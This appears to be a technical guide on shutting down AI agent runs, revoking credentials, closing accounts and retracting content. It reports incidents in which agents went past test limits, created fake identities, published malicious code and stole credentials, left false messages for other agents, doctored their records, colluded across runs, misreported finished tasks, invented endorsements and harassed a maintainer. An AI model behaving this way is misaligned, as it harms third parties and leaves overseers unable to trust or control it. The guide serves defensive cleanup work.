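*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives more information about how long failures can go unnoticed. Wu ran a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs on one computer and documented 22 failures over eight weeks that had set off no useful alarm. They stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person looking at the system's output noticed about 70% of them. Wu classified the failures with the AI model that had helped build the system, which was still in use. Failures in jobs left over from a finished run would probably stay hidden longer, because nobody is reading the output any more.

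Mojabi (2026), in *How a Silent Cron Loop Burned Through My Entire AI Token Budget*, describes cron jobs that used up the whole token budget in 20 minutes. The jobs were supposed to run in separate sessions, but several had an outdated key that pointed to the main session.

### A job left over a weekend

Besides the daily discount email, the shop has a second scheduled job. Suppose it fires every six hours and has no end date. The run ends at 18:00 on day 5, a Friday, and someone notices the job at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. If the next firing after the run ends is at midnight, the job fires four times on Saturday, four times on Sunday and twice on Monday morning, for a total of 10.

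If each firing emails 40 customers, the shop has sent 400 emails that it can't take back. If each firing buys a $25 advertisement, it has spent $250, half the original budget. A check at 09:00 on Saturday would have found only two firings. If the job went unnoticed for 60 days, as the longest of Wu's failures did, it would fire 240 times.

A limit on activity slows this down but doesn't end it. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent manage its own schedule. By default, the system skips jobs once the agent has used 20 work cycles or 500,000 tokens in an hour, then allows them again as the hour passes. This limit would still permit up to 1,260 cycles over the same 63 hours.

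### Why a stop command may not stop the work

An operator who finds a job may still fail to stop it, because many stop commands are only requests. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. Khan replaced the model with small fixed programs, so that any failure had to come from the framework, and recorded when each action took effect. In all five Python frameworks, when Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working on a separate thread, the tool's action still took effect after the framework had confirmed the cancellation.

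This happens because cancellation is usually cooperative. The framework sets a flag or raises an error, and the tool stops when it next reaches a point where it can respond. A tool that is waiting for a bank's server may not reach such a point until the payment has gone through. Tools written to pause and check for cancellation stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried them, but still finished their work in the one JavaScript framework.

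Time limits had similar gaps. In three of the six frameworks, the action took effect after the framework had reported a timeout. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids implying that a timeout would stop the tool. Khan's tests show that these failures are possible but don't measure how often they occur. Thirteen public incident reports describe similar problems with cancelled or resumed runs.

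*Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks and likewise concludes that stopping work under way is mostly cooperative, and that only killing a process forces it to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that when another service acknowledges the cancellation of delegated work, the team knows only that the service accepted or attempted it, not whether subagents, queued messages or prepared actions can still take effect.

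Coding agents have the same problem. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three of them to stop a background task, five times each. Anthropic's Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex stopped the task properly. Google's Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one, and the numbers in its list referred to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. The Claude Code result is the most troublesome, because an operator who trusts the list has no reason to check whether the process is still running. The vendors have been told, so versions later than those tested may behave differently.

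Stopping a run from outside is more dependable. Khan built a gate that every action must pass through and that refuses actions from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another route. Revoking a job's credentials has a similar effect.

### The order of stopping

Before stopping anything, the team should save a list of what is running and which agent started it, because stopping a parent can erase the only record of its children. The order is then:

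1. Block new starts.
2. Stop the schedulers.
3. Stop the subagents, from the top of the delegation tree down.
4. Stop the remaining processes.
5. Delete the machines.
6. Check that nothing restarts.

To block new starts, the team removes the permission to create jobs, sessions and machines, and pauses any queue that feeds them. Otherwise, whatever is still running can replace what the team has just removed. The team stops schedulers next because a job that runs every minute could start a new subagent while the team is still stopping the old ones.

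A parent agent should be stopped before its subagents because it may treat the loss of a subagent as a failure and start another. Cancelling one task can also allow others to start. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the coordinating program cancels a task by killing its process, and tasks waiting for its result then go ahead unless someone changes the plan. Subagents can also have as much access as their parents. In all 45 runs where Li and colleagues checked this, a subagent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could.

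Suppose one of the shop's three subagents started the other two. The team stops that one first and then the other two, because stopping has to begin with whatever can start new actions. The team undoes their work in the opposite order.

For the remaining processes, the team should ask each one to exit, wait a few seconds, and then force it to stop if it is still running. The wait is useful because killing a process between making a payment and recording it leaves the payment unrecorded. If a job is doing serious damage, though, the team should kill it immediately and work out the consequences later. The team should also look for processes that seem to have finished but are still running. In the supercomputer tests, two agents stayed alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds after their last reply because each had started a command that was waiting for input that never came.

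The team should delete machines last because they hold the logs and job tables that show what else the agent started. It should copy these records before deleting anything. Some cloud services automatically replace deleted machines, so the team has to delete the replacement rule first.

Stopped jobs and agents can restart for several reasons. A tool that Wu wrote to keep the cron table matched to a central list recreated duplicate entries three times. In the supercomputer tests, all 16 agents paused when the programs coordinating them went down and their ten-second leases expired, but all 16 resumed about two seconds after those programs came back. A team also should not resume a stopped run to let the agent clean up, because resuming can repeat earlier actions. In two of the frameworks that Khan tested, resuming a run after an approval pause repeated an action that the agent had taken before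 the pause.

The check has to last longer than the longest interval between firings. For the shop, that means looking again after the daily job's usual time on day 6. An empty list doesn't prove that no jobs remain. During the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal. The team can quickly confirm that the tool can see jobs by setting up a harmless one and checking that it is listed.

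### Stopping by name, by label or by account

The team can choose what to stop in three ways. One is stopping by name, which means going through the register and ending each job, session or process by its number. This leaves other people's work alone but misses anything that isn't in the register.

If every cloud resource carries an owner tag with the run's name, one search finds them all, including any that the register missed. The cloud account should add the tag automatically, since an agent may omit it. On a single machine, a separate user account for the agent serves the same purpose, because the operating system can list every process and cron entry that belongs to that user. This search misses any process that an agent with administrator rights starts under another user, and some agents in Shapira and colleagues' study had those rights.

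Destroying the whole cloud account ends everything inside it, including anything nobody knew was there. It also destroys the logs, and it would be reckless if the account held anyone else's work. It doesn't stop anything running outside the account. Suppose that, besides the two jobs and three subagents, the shop's agent had left an untagged cloud function and a workflow on a code-hosting service, and nobody had registered either. Stopping by name or label would end only the jobs and subagents. Destroying the account would also end the cloud function, but the workflow would keep running.

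Ideally, the team opens a separate cloud account for each run. It can then stop jobs, processes and agents by name, search by label for any it missed, copy the logs and delete the account. The team still needs to search the outside services that the agent used.

### Removing abandoned work automatically

Teams forget about runs, so some software looks for abandoned ones and removes them. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)*, a page of software library documentation, describes a function called a reaper, which looks for runs that a user has disconnected from and not resumed. In its example, the reaper checks every minute, cancels any run that has been disconnected for more than 30 minutes and destroys the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the run took place).

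If the time limit is too short, the reaper cancels real work, and if it is too long, an abandoned run keeps costing money. TanStack recommends basing the limit on how long the slowest 1% of tasks take, and checking at intervals much shorter than the limit. With a 30-minute limit and a check every 30 minutes, a run can last almost an hour before the reaper cancels it.

A reaper can fail in the same ways as the work it removes. The team has to schedule TanStack's version and gets no warning if it forgets. The reaper skips a run if it's unclear whether the run has finished and the time limit hasn't passed. If it fails to destroy a sandbox, no later check tries again, the only notice is a line in a log, and the sandbox may keep costing money. The reaper is also a scheduled job that outlives the run, so it needs its own row in the register and someone to read that log.

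## Closing accounts and revoking credentials

After the shop's jobs and subagents stop, its six accounts stay open, and the passwords, keys and tokens the agent used still work. The team has to find every account, shut everyone else out of it and then decide whether to keep it.

### Finding every account

The register is the place to start, but other records can show accounts that it missed.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
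|---|---|---|
| Effects register | Accounts that the agent opened through the tools the team was watching | Accounts it opened by any other route |
| Mailbox | Welcome messages, confirmation links and receipts | Accounts under another address, and any messages the agent deleted |
| Password store | Accounts whose login the agent saved | Accounts whose password appears only in the transcript |
| Payment records | Services that charged the card | Free accounts |

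Suppose the register lists only four of the shop's six accounts because a subagent registered the other two from the command line. The team finds one through a welcome message from an advertising service in the mailbox, and the other through a login for a code-hosting service in the password store. Payment records wouldn't have revealed either account, since both are free. While searching the mailbox, the team should also look for forwarding rules, which may still be sending copies of new mail to another address.

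An agent can also act through accounts that it didn't open. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) describes how coding agents leaked screenshots after developers asked them to show reviewers what a change looked like. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach pictures, so the agents created new public repositories and put the screenshots there. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, some showing customers' billing records. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a check of the company's own GitHub organisation would have missed it.

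The list of accounts should include every personal account the agent could log in to. The team can't close an employee's account, but it can revoke the keys the agent had and remove what the agent created.

### The order of closing

For each account, the order is:

1. Save a record of its contents, settings and activity.
2. Change the password and end every session.
3. Revoke tokens and keys.
4. Change the recovery address and phone number.
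5. Suspend, transfer or delete the account.

The record should include the sign-in history and a list of keys, with what each key allowed and when it was last used. The team needs to save this first because later steps can erase it. For example, OAuth is the system behind most buttons that let one application use an account at another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard also known as RFC 7009, notes that a permission disappears from the user's list once the service has invalidated it. A team that revokes everything before saving that list may never learn which applications the agent had connected.

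Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's credentials, outside contacts, instructions and approvals. Checking this is much easier before an incident than during one.

The team should save the record first unless the credential is already public. In that case, it should revoke the credential immediately, because other agents may be looking for it. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reported on models that had found and used publicly exposed keys.

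A session keeps a browser signed in after someone has entered the password. Changing the password ends other sessions at only some services, so the team should also use the "sign out everywhere" control if there is one. Otherwise, a saved copy of the agent's browser may still be signed in.

API keys, which programs send in place of a password, usually keep working after a password change too, and many have no expiry date, so the team has to delete each one. It should also disconnect any applications the agent linked to each other. If the agent let the mailing service read the shop's customer list, for example, the mailing service has its own token for that list.

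Whoever controls an account's recovery address can request a new password and undo all the previous steps. All six of the shop's accounts use the agent's mailbox for recovery. The team should switch them to an address that a named person reads, and close the agent's mailbox last. If the team bought the mailbox's domain for the experiment, it should keep paying for the domain while any account still uses an address on it. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can recreate the old address and receive the password resets.

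If the team has no working login for an account, it has to ask the service for help. A confirmation email or receipt may persuade the service that the account belongs to the team, which is another reason not to empty the mailbox early.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

OAuth uses two kinds of token, both issued by a server called the authorisation server. A program sends an access token with every request to a service. When that token expires, the program can exchange a refresh token for a new access token.

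To revoke a token under RFC 7009, the program sends the token and its own credentials to the authorisation server. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates it. If the team deletes the agent's machine without saving the token and credentials, it has to look for a way to revoke the permission in the account's settings instead.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends support for revoking access tokens, so revoking a refresh token can leave the current access token working. How long that token keeps working depends on how the service checks it.

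Some access tokens are only reference numbers. The service checks each token with the authorisation server every time it receives one, so revocation takes effect almost immediately. There may be a short delay while the revocation reaches all the servers.

Other access tokens are self-contained. The token itself states whose it is, what it allows and when it expires, and it carries a digital signature from the authorisation server. A service can check the signature and the expiry time without contacting anyone. This is fast, but the service doesn't learn that the authorisation server has revoked the token unless the operators have built a separate way to tell it. Without one, the token stays valid until it expires:

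remaining exposure = lifetime − age

Suppose the shop's agent received a self-contained access token at 17:40, with a lifetime of 60 minutes, and the team revokes the refresh token at 18:05. The access token still works for another 35 minutes, until 18:40. A leftover script that emails one customer every 10 seconds could send 210 emails in that time. If the lifetime were 24 hours, the access token would work until 17:40 the next day, and the script could send 8,490 emails.

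If the team doesn't know when the agent last received a token, it should assume the token's full lifetime remains, because the agent may have received it just before the revocation. The formula works only after the team has revoked the refresh token, since whoever holds it can keep renewing access until then.

Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as one way to limit the delay. A team that chooses its own token lifetimes should keep them to a few minutes for anything that can send messages or spend money. An outside service usually sets the lifetime itself, but the team can find it out before the run and wait for it to pass before declaring the account closed.

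The server's reply can also mislead someone who is revoking tokens by hand. The server returns the same success code, 200, whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one. This makes sense for a program, since an invalid token is already useless. But if an engineer pastes in the wrong string, the server still returns 200 while the real token keeps working. A 503 code means that the service is unavailable, so the team must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

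The most direct way to check that a token has been revoked is to make a harmless request with it and see whether the service refuses. Under the standard, programs are not supposed to use a token after a success reply to the revocation request, so the team should run this test once, deliberately, on an account it owns, rather than have the agent's software do it automatically.

A team with many accounts would benefit from a single command that revokes everything. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that security tools and the systems that manage an organisation's logins could send to make an authorisation server revoke all of a user's tokens and require the user to sign in again. The February version was a draft, due to expire on August 29, 2026, and not a standard, so a team shouldn't count on outside services supporting it.

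### Suspending, transferring or deleting

After the team has shut everyone else out, it can take its time over what to do with the account.

Suspending an account blocks its use but keeps its contents and name. It is the safest choice while the team is still investigating, because the team can reverse it. Some services don't let customers suspend their own accounts, but a team can get much of the same effect by revoking every credential and leaving the account unused. The drawbacks are that charges may continue, customers' personal data stays on the service, and someone has to remember that the account exists.

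Transferring the account to a named person makes sense if other people still depend on it, such as customers with open orders who need someone to answer them. Some services forbid transfers, though, and the new holder may take over whatever the agent agreed to. If the agent registered the account under an invented person's name, transferring it would continue the deception, so the team should ask the service how to correct the name or close the account.

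Deleting an account leaves nothing for an intruder to take over and can remove personal data that the team has no reason to keep. But it may also destroy the sign-in history and sent messages needed to work out what happened, and it can leave the team unable to remove content or answer complaints. Some services also let a stranger register a deleted account's name and receive visitors who follow old links. This is most dangerous on a site that distributes software, because other people's programs may download a package by its owner's name, and the new owner can publish different code under that name.

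Deletion can also fail without anyone noticing. Some services wait several weeks before deleting an account and cancel the deletion if anyone signs in during that time, so a forgotten session could bring the account back.

For the shop, the decisions might be:

| Account | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web host | Suspend, then delete after the audit | The logs show who changed the product page |
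| Mailing service | Keep until the refund arrives, then delete | The team needs the account to cancel the subscription |
| Shop platform | Transfer to the project lead | Customers may have questions about their orders |
| Freelance site | Transfer to the project lead | The designer is due to deliver on day 9 |
| Advertising service | Delete | The agent never used it |
| Code-hosting service | Empty it but keep the name | Other people may have linked to it |

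Keeping an empty account costs little and keeps others from taking its name. But the account still needs an entry in the register, an owner, and a password that only the owner has.

### What the UK AI Security Institute's agents left behind

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 incident is a much larger example of leftover accounts and credentials. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to reach a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs and gave them internet access so they could download tools. From July 25 to 28, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

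Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two actions came from one of AISI's 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, which lasted more than 30 hours, an agent mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the test. It proposed malicious code to the project, created GitHub accounts under false identities, and used one to endorse the proposal. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. Willison (2026), drawing on AISI's technical report, adds that the agent left a fake automated message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that the proposal had been approved.

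A maintainer refused the code. Another GitHub user, who suspected it was malicious, ran it in an isolated container, which the agent briefly gained access to. AISI found no evidence that the agent got any further or that anyone came to real harm. After the warning, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A team investigating such an account therefore can't rely on what the account now shows, and should ask the service for its own records.

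A different Mythos 5 run left far more material. Chaos Labs' summary of the technical report, *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, lists 145 repositories, 33 software releases, 4 public text snippets and 4 GitHub organisations. Code from these repositories ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping software packages up to date. Files the agent had only stored on GitHub therefore triggered work on someone else's machines. GitHub builds those containers to handle untrusted code, so this doesn't mean the agent had broken into GitHub.

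One of the public snippets contained an access token for the agent's GitHub account. Agents in separate runs found it, took control of the account and used one of its repositories as a message board. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that one agent set rules for the others on sharing the account's limited number of requests and posting any solutions they found. AISI also reports that later agents followed instructions an agent had left for reusing its accounts and files.

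The agent in the GPT-5.6 Sol run also found the token, which another run had left in public. After using the GitHub account, it registered accounts with six services that provide internet names or relay traffic, to try to make a server on its test machine reachable from outside. The setup never worked, according to Noqta, a website that summarised the report, but the six accounts still existed.

On July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine. Within the hour, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. SC Media reports that AISI also suspended access to four models across the organisation. GitHub then helped AISI remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had dealt with. Lowenstein Sandler adds that GitHub also helped suspend the account. AISI says in its blog post that it contacted other affected parties too, but it doesn't explain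 what happened to the accounts at the six network services.

Closing the accounts at the end of the experiment would not have kept these runs apart, because other agents were using the token during the experiment. Someone would have had to revoke it as soon as it appeared in public. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and found the accounts only because its general security monitoring detected the traffic.

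### When one run changes the next

Something similar happened on a larger scale at OpenAI that month, in the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had set up on July 8. By the end of July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

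Agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 joined the board, and other agents were still using it after the runs of the attack's main coordinators had ended. Some agents set up automatic triggers that sent information about the scoring to the board after their own runs ended. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

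This is a problem for measuring what agents can do, even if nobody is harmed. Researchers usually treat repeated runs as independent pieces of evidence, but the runs aren't independent if one can leave something for the next.

Suppose an agent can solve a task without help in 20% of runs. A team runs it 10 times in a row, and the first successful run leaves its solution on a public page that every later run finds and copies. Run number i then succeeds unless all of the first i runs would have failed without help, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8ⁱ. The expected number of successes in the 10 runs is:

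10 − (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 6.4

The team would report a success rate of about 64% for an agent whose real rate is 20%. The later successes also provide almost no evidence of the agent's unaided ability, because they all depend on the same solution.

Sharing can also lower scores. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents, and some of them crashed or ended their own runs. So a team can't correct for contamination simply by lowering the scores.

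Leftovers from earlier runs also make models harder to compare, because a model tested later may find more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the exposed token only because another agent had put it there. Its two actions are evidence of what it may do when it finds a working credential, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a clean environment. AISI similarly explains that the 19 actions it counted belonged to a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. It would therefore be wrong to treat 10 runs out of 122 as a rate for unconnected runs.

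A team that discovers such a leftover doesn't have to throw away the whole experiment. Runs that ended before the leftover appeared are unaffected. For the rest, the team can search the transcripts for the account name, the token and the address of the page. It should report any runs that made contact as a separate group, and repeat them in a clean environment if the result matters. Finding no matches is good evidence, but not proof, that a run made no contact. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale, so the service's access logs are a valuable second source.

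To prevent the problem, each run needs its own accounts and credentials as well as a freshly wiped machine. The team should revoke the old accounts and credentials and wait for any remaining exposure to end before starting the next run. Simultaneous runs also need separate storage. The agents in OpenAI's evaluations first noticed each other through a shared service for downloading software packages, which nobody had intended as a means of communication.

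With live access, even this can't guarantee that runs are independent, because agents may leave information for later runs on any public page they can edit. Before starting the next run, the team can at least search the sites the previous agent used. It can also shuffle the order in which it tests different models. Shuffling keeps one model from always going last and finding everything the others left, though it doesn't remove the contamination.

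## Withdrawing published content and sent messages

The shop's team now controls all six accounts, but the product page is still online and the 11 emails are still in other people's mailboxes. The team should take down the page before suspending its web host account.

### The original, the copies and the consequences

"Removal" can mean taking down the original, removing the copies, or undoing what readers or machines did because of the content.

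Suppose the shop sells a mug, and the agent's product page wrongly describes it as dishwasher-safe. The team can delete the page in a minute, but a price-comparison site may already have copied the description, and a web archive may have saved the whole page. The team can ask both to remove their copies, but either can refuse. Meanwhile, a customer has bought a mug and cracked it in the dishwasher. Deleting every copy of the description doesn't undo that damage, and it may hurt the customer, who can no longer show what the page said.

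The team should write to its customers before it writes to the archive, because a customer who still trusts the description may soon ruin a second mug, while an archived copy that nobody opens does little harm.

It should also check every removal itself in a signed-out browser, because Shapira and colleagues found that an agent's report of success can be wrong.

### Steps for each kind of content

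As with accounts, the team should save a copy of the content or message and record its address and the time before removing it. The next steps depend on who holds each copy.

| Content | What the team can do | What needs the platform | What needs other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Delete the page and its files | Dropping it from search results and archives | Deleting saved copies |
| Code contribution | Close the proposal and delete its own comments | Removing the proposal from public view | Reversing accepted code; deleting forks and downloads |
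| Software package | Withdraw or delete the release | Blocking the package | Uninstalling it; replacing exposed credentials |
| Post | Delete it | Removing copies that other users uploaded | Deleting screenshots and quotations |
| Email | Stop it before it leaves; ask the recipient to ignore it | Recalling it, where the mail system allows that | Deleting it and any forwarded copies |

Deleting a web page often leaves its pictures and documents online at their own addresses, so the team should delete those too. The server should then answer requests for the page with code 410, which means the page is permanently gone. A common mistake is to block search engines from visiting the address at the same time, because they then can't detect that the page is gone and may keep listing it.

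If the maintainers (the people who look after a project) haven't accepted a code contribution, the team can close the proposal, though the discussion usually stays visible. If they have accepted it, only they can reverse it, and the old code remains in the project's history and in any release that included it. Deleting a public GitHub repository doesn't delete its forks, which are copies that other users keep under their own accounts. Even rejected code can have effects because anyone can run it, as a GitHub user did with the malicious contribution in the AISI incident.

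PyPI lets a publisher "yank" a release, which makes installers skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. Yanking suits a release that is faulty but not harmful, because it doesn't suddenly break other people's software. A harmful release needs deletion and a report to the registry's security staff. Neither step removes the package from machines that have already installed it. If the package is only faulty, publishing a corrected version with a higher number may help more than deleting the release, because people who update will receive the fix.

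Deleting a post on a social network doesn't delete screenshots of it. On networks made up of independent servers, such as Mastodon, the author's server sends the others a request to delete their copies, but nothing forces them to comply.

Email is the hardest to withdraw. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", and cancelling it in that time prevents delivery. Later recall generally works only between mailboxes in the same organisation, so it wouldn't help with the shop's suppliers. As a precaution, the agent can send a link to a price list instead of attaching the list. The team can then replace or remove the list, and a supplier who hasn't yet followed the link will never see the old prices.

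### A package that was online for an hour

A malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published on PyPI shows that the time content spends online can be a very poor guide to its effects. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The model registered a free email address, used it to open a PyPI account, and published a package meant for the fictional company to install. It published three versions, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

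The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs Python packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into one of its databases. Anthropic reports that early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that everything was a simulation. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for part of the exercise.

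An hour is a fast takedown, but the package still reached 15 systems in that time. If the shop's product page was online for 96 hours and had three visitors, the package reached five times as many systems as the page had visitors, in about 1% of the time.

The number of installations isn't a good measure either. Fifteen installations on empty test machines might have done no damage, but one on a machine with working credentials led to a break-in. If the security company's scanner was the first of the 15, removing the package after ten minutes would have prevented most of the installations but not the break-in. That order is plausible because a company that checks new packages for malware has good reason to install them early.

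After a takedown like this, the team needs to know who installed the package, what it could reach on each machine and whether anyone has used what it took. The registry's download counts are a start, but they don't identify machines, and one download by a mirror can supply many users. Each machine's owner has to investigate the rest, and replace any exposed credentials because a stolen password still works after the package is removed.

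That makes telling the owners more urgent than cleaning up the registry. Anthropic identified the incident on July 24 and notified the affected organisations and its testing partner on July 27. It also gave PyPI technical details for recognising the package. In its July post, Anthropic didn't identify the owners of the other 14 systems or say what happened to the collection point where the model had gathered the stolen credentials. In September, it wrote that it had notified all affected parties.

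### Thank-you emails from AI Village

Strangers can resent what an agent publishes or sends even when it isn't malware. AI Village is a public experiment, run by the nonprofit Sage, in which agents with their own computers and email accounts work towards goals that change every week or so. Its agents have sent at least two large batches of email to people who had never contacted them.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 blog post, describes the earlier batch. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, promoting a tool for checking benefits eligibility and a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

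The falsehoods grew as the agents repeated them. For the game, the agents invented testimonials, usage figures and teachers who used it in class. The charity Heifer International turned down the benefits tool in two replies. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool, and the agents were soon telling other charities that Heifer was deploying it globally. A correction would have to reach Heifer as well as the recipients, because Heifer had no way of knowing that the agents were claiming its endorsement. The post doesn't report a correction to either.

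In December, the project asked ten agents to perform random acts of kindness. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page about that week, reports hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. Its day-by-day summary, which was written by a language model and may contain errors, mentions a running total of 157 acts by Christmas Day but only one confirmed positive response. The agents had checked thoroughly that each email was sent, which is much easier than checking whether anyone wanted it.

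On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5, running as an agent in AI Village, sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go language. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious complaint about the resources that AI companies consume and the insult of being thanked by their machines. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) traced the email through the data behind AI Village's public replay page. The agent had found Pike's address in a public code record and sent the email about six minutes later. By the next day, AI Village controlled only two of the five copies of the text, those in the agent's sent folder and the replay data. The others were in Pike's mailbox, his Bluesky post and Willison's article.

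Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents directly. Van Rossum, who created Python, wrote a single word: "Stop."

On December 26, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, so about half an hour later he also banned proposals and comments on GitHub. A rule about one channel can push an agent into another. A ban on all unsolicited contact would have covered both email and GitHub. Binksmith conceded that the team probably should have acted when the agents began emailing charities. The email rule came five weeks after the blog post about those emails.

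The rule was only an instruction, which an agent can ignore. But Willison noted that even disabling the agents' email accounts wouldn't be enough, since an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere. A team can use both an instruction and a filter. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes a filter for agents' mailboxes that can reject any email to a recipient who isn't on an approved list before it is sent. The service stores no sent copy of a rejected email, so the team has to check the transcript to find out that the agent tried to send it.

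### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a person to take part in every code contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records that the post accused him of bias and gatekeeping and included claims he disputed.

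In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on him without direction, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's public activity supports the first explanation. It worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours after it started.

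Within the same 59 hours, the agent published an apology but left the attack online. Its operator, who later came forward anonymously, said he had told it to "act more professional" after it reported negative feedback. He let it run for six days after the attack appeared. The team in the shop could make the same mistake if it checked that an agent had apologised but not that the original was gone.

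By then, the attack had caused effects that removing the agent's blog post could not undo. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had generated them. It took the article down, but an archived copy survived.

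The agent's GitHub account stayed online after the agent stopped, partly because Shambaugh had asked GitHub not to delete it, so that a public record would remain. He had also asked the operator to shut the agent down. In his later posts, he doesn't report that anyone took the attack down. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, which made its internal files unrecoverable.

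This is nearly the opposite of what a team should do. The attack stayed online after the agent apologized, while the operator destroyed files that might have shown how it came about. Shambaugh had asked for the history of the file that defined the agent's personality, which could show whether a person or the agent had written its most combative lines. The operator published a version of that file, but outsiders can no longer check it against what was on the machine.

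The case also shows that the person harmed may not want everything deleted. If a post reveals an address or makes threats, the team should hide it immediately and consult the person afterwards. Otherwise, the team should first ask the person whether to delete the post or leave it up with a clear notice.

### Who sees a correction

A correction is a compensating action, so the false statement remains and the true one helps only people who see it.

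AI Village changed its post about the 300 emails to say that the agents "attempted to send" them, but Willison's article still quotes an earlier version, which said they "sent" them. Readers of the article therefore get the old wording, which makes the episode sound several times larger than it was.

Anthropic made a more important correction. In July, it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and reported that its models had believed the real systems were simulated. In September, it wrote in a separate post that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. The July post's only correction note, dated August 3, concerns the name of an OpenAI evaluation, so anyone who reaches that post through an old link may never learn of the later correction.

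Axios handled a smaller error better in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. The editors corrected the story and added a note explaining that the models had not "escaped" their test environment. New readers get the correct version and can see what changed. But people who read the first version have no reason to come back, so a team that knows who relied on a false statement should write to them directly.

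A correction should also specify what was wrong. Ars Technica's retraction notice said the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh reports that some readers took this to mean the attack on him had not happened as described, when the problem was the invented quotations. He asked Ars to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction. That is good advice for most false statements, but not for malicious code or private information.

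### When a second message does more harm than silence

It can be tempting to send a correction to everyone who received the original. But each correction takes up someone's time, and some people will read it who never read the first message. A rough test is to send a correction if

p × h > c

where p is the chance that the recipient will act on the mistake, h is the harm if they do and c is the cost of the second message to the recipient.

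Suppose the shop's agent mistakenly told a supplier that the shop would order 500 mugs. If there is a 50% chance that the supplier will set the mugs aside, at a cost of $200, a correction saves $100 on average and takes a minute to read, so the team should send it at once. Now suppose the agent thanked a stranger for the wrong piece of software. The stranger has nothing to act on, so p is close to zero and a correction would be another unwanted email.

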